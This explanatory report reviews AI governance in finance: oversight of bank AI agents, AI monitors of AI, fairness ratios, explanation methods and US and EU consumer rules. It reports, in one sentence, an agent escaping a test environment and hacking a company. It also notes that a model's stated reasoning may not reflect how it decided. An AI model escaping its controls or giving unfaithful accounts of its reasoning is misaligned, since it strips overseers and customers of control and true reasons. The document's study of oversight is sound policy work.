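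Approval rates are hard to interpret. A reviewer who agrees with the model 99% of the time may be rubber-stamping, or the model may be right that often. A bank could find out by slipping applications with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would cost little and give a supervisor much better evidence of human oversight than a written policy requiring it.

### Agents that take hundreds of steps

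Crisanto and colleagues wrote before AI agents were common in banks and say little about them. Their example of an autonomous system accepts applications automatically. It makes one decision per customer, so there is an obvious moment for a person to step in.

An agent working on the café owner's loan might request her tax return, look up her credit history, estimate next year's takings and write a recommendation. If it misreads the tax return, the credit officer gets a recommendation that is well argued but based on a wrong number. The FSB's draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, and that watching agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as their use grows.

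The draft therefore puts more weight on limits that people set in advance. For highly autonomous AI, it describes a form of oversight called human-in-command, in which people decide how much freedom an agent has and set its guardrails. Firms can define which actions an agent must never take and which need human approval. They can also log its intermediate steps, including the data and tools it used. Where agents handle money, the options include requiring one or two people to approve amounts above a set limit and denying agents direct access to payment systems.

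The final version in October went further. It calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune. Triggers are more useful than a general call for oversight because a bank can build them into its software and an auditor can test them. But they cover only the dangers someone anticipated, and the final text warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

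US bank examiners now have a similar framework. It partly fills the gap left in April, when regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with more direct human oversight where those consequences are serious. An agent's risk depends mainly on the harm it could do and how much it can do on its own, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, although the wording is almost as tentative as the 2024 paper's. The OCC used AI to prepare the framework, and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

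#### A fraud agent whose rules people approve

The FSB's draft describes a large international bank that was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day across its payments and digital channels. Its data scientists and engineers built an agent in three months. The agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them, and the fraud analytics team reviews and approves every new rule before the bank uses it. The bank has written or revised three quarters of its card fraud rules with the agent's help. Its fraud losses for the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, partly because of the agent, according to the draft.

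This arrangement avoids much of the conflict between intervention and efficiency, because people approve a rule once and software then applies it to millions of payments. In the 2024 paper's terms, people are in the loop when the bank makes a rule and on the loop when it checks a payment. A lender could do the same by having an agent propose changes to its lending criteria. It would have to be more careful, though, because a bad lending rule may take years to show up in defaults, whereas customers soon report a fraudulent payment.

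The case doesn't prove that the human check works. The draft doesn't report how many proposed rules the team rejected, or whether the rejected ones would have done harm. The agent may have contributed more to the fall in losses than its reviewers did. The FSB also chose the case to illustrate good practice.

#### AI that monitors AI

If people can't follow every step an AI system takes, software might be able to. The FSB's draft accepts that monitoring may in some cases have to be continuous or done by AI, and it describes systems that alert people when something looks wrong. Some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which their international body calls "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker.

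A monitoring system can read all of an agent's steps, where a person might sample a few, and it isn't prone to human lapses in attention. But it may miss the same errors as the agent, particularly if both run on the same supplier's model, and the lack of alerts would then reassure people without good reason. People would still have to test the monitor, ideally by planting errors, as a bank could do to test its human reviewers. They would also have to decide which alerts stop the agent and which only go into a report.

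A stop button like Qatar's works only if the overseer knows what the system is doing and the controls can still reach it. An agent may not meet these conditions. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune. For an agent, limits on which systems and accounts it can use may therefore matter more than a stop button.

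The general position that Crisanto and colleagues took in 2024 still holds. Human intervention is still meant to limit harm, and the trade-off they described between it and efficiency has become sharper. Their three forms of involvement are less adequate now, because a bank can't use them to decide which of an agent's several hundred steps need a person. It is also no longer enough to say that governance frameworks "might" need to specify the human role. A bank that gives an agent access to customers' accounts has to settle in advance what the agent may do alone. Otherwise, a supervisor has little to examine.

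## Fairness, ethics and the protection of customers

Reviewers who assess applications one at a time can miss discrimination, so someone must also look at the decisions together and judge whether the pattern is fair. Crisanto and colleagues found two ideas of fairness in the guidance they reviewed in 2024. Distributive fairness means that AI decisions do not discriminate, and procedural fairness means that customers learn about a decision and can question it.

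Guidance mentions distributive fairness more often than procedural fairness, although distributive fairness is harder to measure and achieve. Procedural fairness looks easier because a bank can tell customers that it uses AI, give reasons for its decisions and review them on request, but giving reasons is hard when nobody at the bank can explain how the model reached its answer. A bank can also achieve one kind of fairness without the other. For example, it might explain every refusal clearly and hear every appeal but still refuse far too many people from one part of town.

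Unfair outcomes don't require anyone to intend them. Crisanto and colleagues use three categories of bias from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all of which can arise without prejudice:

- Systemic bias comes from institutions and the wider society. If a bank had few branches in poor districts for decades, its records contain few good borrowers from there.
- Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that don't represent the population. A model that learned mostly from salaried employees may misjudge seasonal workers.
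- Human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. An officer may read a low score as a verdict on someone's character.

### What an approval ratio shows

To illustrate distributive fairness, suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 600 from group A and 450 from group B. Group B's approval rate is 45%, which is 0.75 times group A's rate of 60%. With this many applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A 1978 US guideline on hiring treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the lender would have needed 480 approvals in group B to reach that ratio. But the threshold was only a rule of thumb, and it was meant for hiring rather than lending.

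The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. The lender's figures might look like this when it separates applicants by income:

| Applicants | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 560 of 800 | 350 of 500 | 70% in both groups |
| Lower income | 40 of 200 | 100 of 500 | 20% in both groups |
| All | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 60% in A, 45% in B |

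Here the lender treats people in the same income band alike, so the whole gap comes from group B's lower incomes. Many people would call that fair, since income affects whether someone can repay. Others would reply that group B may earn less because of past discrimination, which the model now carries into lending. Statistics can narrow that disagreement but can't settle it. If another model predicted repayment about as well with a ratio of 0.85, the lender would find it hard to justify keeping the first.

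A ratio of 1 wouldn't prove that the lender was fair, either. The lender might approve equal shares of both groups but choose badly within one, refusing people who would have repaid. It might also charge one group more, which the ratio wouldn't show because it covers only approvals. To calculate the ratio, the lender must know who belongs to which group, which is often sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health. EU guidance requires a strict process for using such data to find and correct bias.

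In 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance that, according to Crisanto and colleagues, bars insurers from using AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can demonstrate that the system does not discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. The guidance sets out detailed steps for the assessment, including quantitative measures to consider. An approval ratio would be a natural starting point, and an insurer that found a gap like the one above would presumably have to account for it before using the model. This helps customers considerably, because they can't see the pattern themselves.

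Singapore's approach is looser. In 2018 its central bank published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), which it had developed with the industry. Under these principles, firms should regularly review their data and models to minimise unintentional bias, and AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it. This exception leaves the hardest judgement, such as the one about incomes, to the firm. The central bank then started the Veritas Initiative to make the principles usable. The initiative has produced assessment methods, a technical toolkit and case studies, and has tested the FEAT method inside firms' existing governance. This work helps firms measure fairness, but it can't determine how much unfairness is acceptable.

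### Missing people and two kinds of accuracy

Data can also be biased because some people prefer to keep theirs private. In their 2026 paper, Crisanto and colleagues report that women appear much less willing than men to share personal data in return for better financial offers, and older people much less willing than younger ones. A model may therefore have less data on women and older customers and assess them less accurately. This is awkward for privacy law, since people who sensibly protect their data may make the model worse for others like them.

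Firms can fill some gaps in their data with synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records. This can reduce bias, but research cited in the 2026 paper found that training models indiscriminately on AI-generated content makes them worse at predicting unlikely events. Their predictions could well be wrong for people with unusual finances.

The word "accuracy" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. In data protection law, it means that personal data are correct and complete. In AI, it usually means how often a system's predictions are right on test cases with known answers. Suppose a customer's file wrongly shows a missed payment. Her data are inaccurate in the legal sense even if the model is right about 95% of borrowers, and she can generally ask the bank to correct the data.

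A customer has a weaker case if their file is correct but their predicted risk of default is too high. The law doesn't require every prediction to be right, and a model with 100% accuracy has often learned its training data too closely to work well on new cases. An EU advisory body said in 2007 that a prediction about someone counts as new personal data, but the question remains unsettled.

The term "fairness" has a similar problem. In data protection, it means handling people's data in ways they would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm, which is broader and vaguer than avoiding discrimination. A bank could meet the data protection standard when it collects data and still end up with a ratio of 0.75.

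### Ethics as part of governance

The 2021 review that the first FSI paper updated had treated ethics as a separate theme. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues found that newer guidance covered ethics less explicitly and that it was "somewhat folded into" governance and accountability. They define ethics more broadly than fairness, including privacy, equality, diversity and social justice, and say it depends on a society's norms. To put it into practice, some authorities ask firms for a code of conduct on AI, policies for obtaining data lawfully, diverse input data and a careful review of training data.

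A supervisor can ask who approved a bank's code of conduct and whether anyone reviewed the training data, even though it can't inspect the bank's ethics directly. Ethical norms also differ between countries, and a financial authority has no special competence to decide which are right.

When ethics is put under governance, firms may overlook whether they should do something at all. An insurer could build a model that finds customers who are unlikely to shop around, perhaps because they are elderly or recently bereaved, and raise their premiums. The model might be accurate and well documented, with a named owner and a signed code of conduct. Conduct rules might still stop it, because exploiting vulnerable customers is a familiar harm, but an approval process that checks only roles and documents would let it through. Putting ethics under governance seems reasonable as long as someone with the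 power to refuse has to consider what the model is for.

### Reasons for refusing someone

Consumer protection rules generally require lenders and insurers to tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. US lawyers call this an adverse action notice. The reasons help people correct mistakes, improve their chances next time or notice possible discrimination. With a simple scorecard, the lender can see which answers lost the applicant the most points.

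A complex model strains this duty because its inputs interact. A short job history might count against someone only if she has also moved recently and wants a large loan, so no single factor is "the" reason. Generative AI is worse, since it has billions of parameters and its answers can vary. Some US lenders limit a model's complexity from the start, some apply explanation methods to the finished model, and some do both. Three common methods work as follows:

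| Method | How it works | What it might tell an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate, such as LIME | Changes her data slightly, watches how the output moves and fits a simpler model to the results | Debt and job history mattered most in your case |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Divides the prediction among the inputs | Debt accounted for 40% of the result |
| Counterfactual | Looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision | With £2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan |

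The 2024 paper's evidence on these methods is now mainly of historical interest. A 2021 study by the research group FinRegLab found that some of them did not reliably capture the important features of credit models' behaviour. In a 2023 European Banking Authority survey, 40% of respondents used Shapley values, 28% better reporting and documentation, 20% graphical tools and 8% sensitivity analysis. The survey covered models for calculating banks' capital, so it shows how banks explained models to themselves and their supervisors, not to customers who had been refused credit. Both sources contain little about generative AI.

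The FSI returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues), which sets out more fully how explanations can fail. Crisanto did not work on this paper, though two of its four authors had worked on the 2024 one. An explanation may not match what the model actually did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different one. There is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can sound plausible. Plausible but misleading explanations could do customers the most harm. An applicant who is told that her debts were too high may spend a year paying them off and then be refused again because the real reason still applies.

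They also warn that the reasoning a language model gives doesn't necessarily show how it reached its conclusion. A bank that lets the model explain its own decision to refuse a customer may therefore send a fluent letter that isn't true.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may work better than technical explanations for ordinary customers. Counterfactuals are easier to act on. However, any of several small changes might have reversed a decision, and the lender chooses which to mention. A counterfactual such as "if you had been in your job for five more years" is also not much help to someone who needs a loan now.

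Their most useful addition is the recommendation that model risk guidance explicitly cover what firms owe to customers affected by a model, which they found missing from the guidance of several authorities. Authorities would also have to define terms such as explainability and interpretability. The 2024 paper follows NIST in using explainability to mean how a system reached a decision and interpretability to mean why, while the 2025 paper reverses the two definitions.

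### Judging results instead of explanations

These failures strengthen the case of the firms that want supervisors to check a system's controls or results instead of its explanations. Checking results is useful because an approval ratio can show that a lender refuses a whole group too often, which even a true explanation of one refusal can't show. A complex model may also find good borrowers whom a simple scorecard would reject.

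But good average results don't help someone who was refused a loan by mistake. If her file wrongly records a missed payment, the lender's overall figures may still look perfect, and she would need a reason for the refusal to find the error. Supervisors should therefore ask for both tests of outcomes and reasons for individual decisions.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers first show how much better a complex model performs than a simpler one. Supervisors could then accept a model that falls slightly short of their standard for explanations if it performs clearly and significantly better. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its results, strengthen human oversight and stay ready to stop using it.

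This seems right for detecting fraud, where the bank mainly needs to catch thieves. It is less convincing for refusing loans, because relaxing the standard for model risk would not remove the separate duty to give applicants reasons. The compromise also assumes that more complex models perform better, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a Canadian report that found this isn't always so.

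### What a refused customer can demand

According to the guidance that Crisanto and colleagues reviewed in 2024, firms should tell customers in plain language when they are dealing with AI and how it affects decisions about them. If the effect could be significant, customers should also be able to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. Under Singapore's principles, the reviewer should consider relevant information that the customer supplies and the firm can verify. For example, a café owner whose income fell during roadworks could send in the council's notice of the street closure.

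Crisanto and his co-authors make a narrower suggestion, that consumer protection rules may need an update to state what firms must disclose when they refuse someone credit or insurance because of an AI decision. This is a modest and good suggestion, but they don't draft the rule. It would have to specify whether the firm must mention AI at all, how specific the reasons must be, and whether customers get them automatically or only on request, as in some countries now.

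#### The United States

US policy has since moved in the opposite direction. The 2024 paper cites *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), on lenders' duty to give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for refusals (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The 2026 FSI paper still presents the 2023 circular as a current requirement, ten months after its withdrawal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give reasons, but they now have less official guidance on applying that duty to AI.

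The change to distributive fairness is larger. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had included an "effects test". A neutral-looking lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. A final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test, effective 21 July, and states that the Act does not provide for this kind of liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

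Intent is a poor test for a model, because a model has no intent and all three of NIST's categories of bias can occur without it. If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the lender with a ratio of 0.75 might have had to justify its model under the old test. The bureau would now want evidence that somebody meant to discriminate, and there may be none. The 2024 claim that existing financial rules already cover fairness is therefore much weaker for US lending than it was when Crisanto and colleagues made it.

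The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent positions from Congress, courts and regulators. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it was unclear when the rule came out whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Lenders therefore can't be sure that the old liability has gone, and a careful lender would probably keep calculating its approval ratios.

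#### The European Union

European customers have more formal rights. The AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the main factors behind it. But borrowers who are refused credit may struggle to use this right until December 2027, when the Act's high-risk duties start to apply to credit scoring.

Data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A bank might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever a credit score suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

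The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive comes closest to the update that Crisanto and his co-authors want. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so there is little experience of them yet. The directive covers only credit, so someone whom an algorithm turns down for life insurance still has to rely mainly on general data protection law and any national insurance rules that apply.
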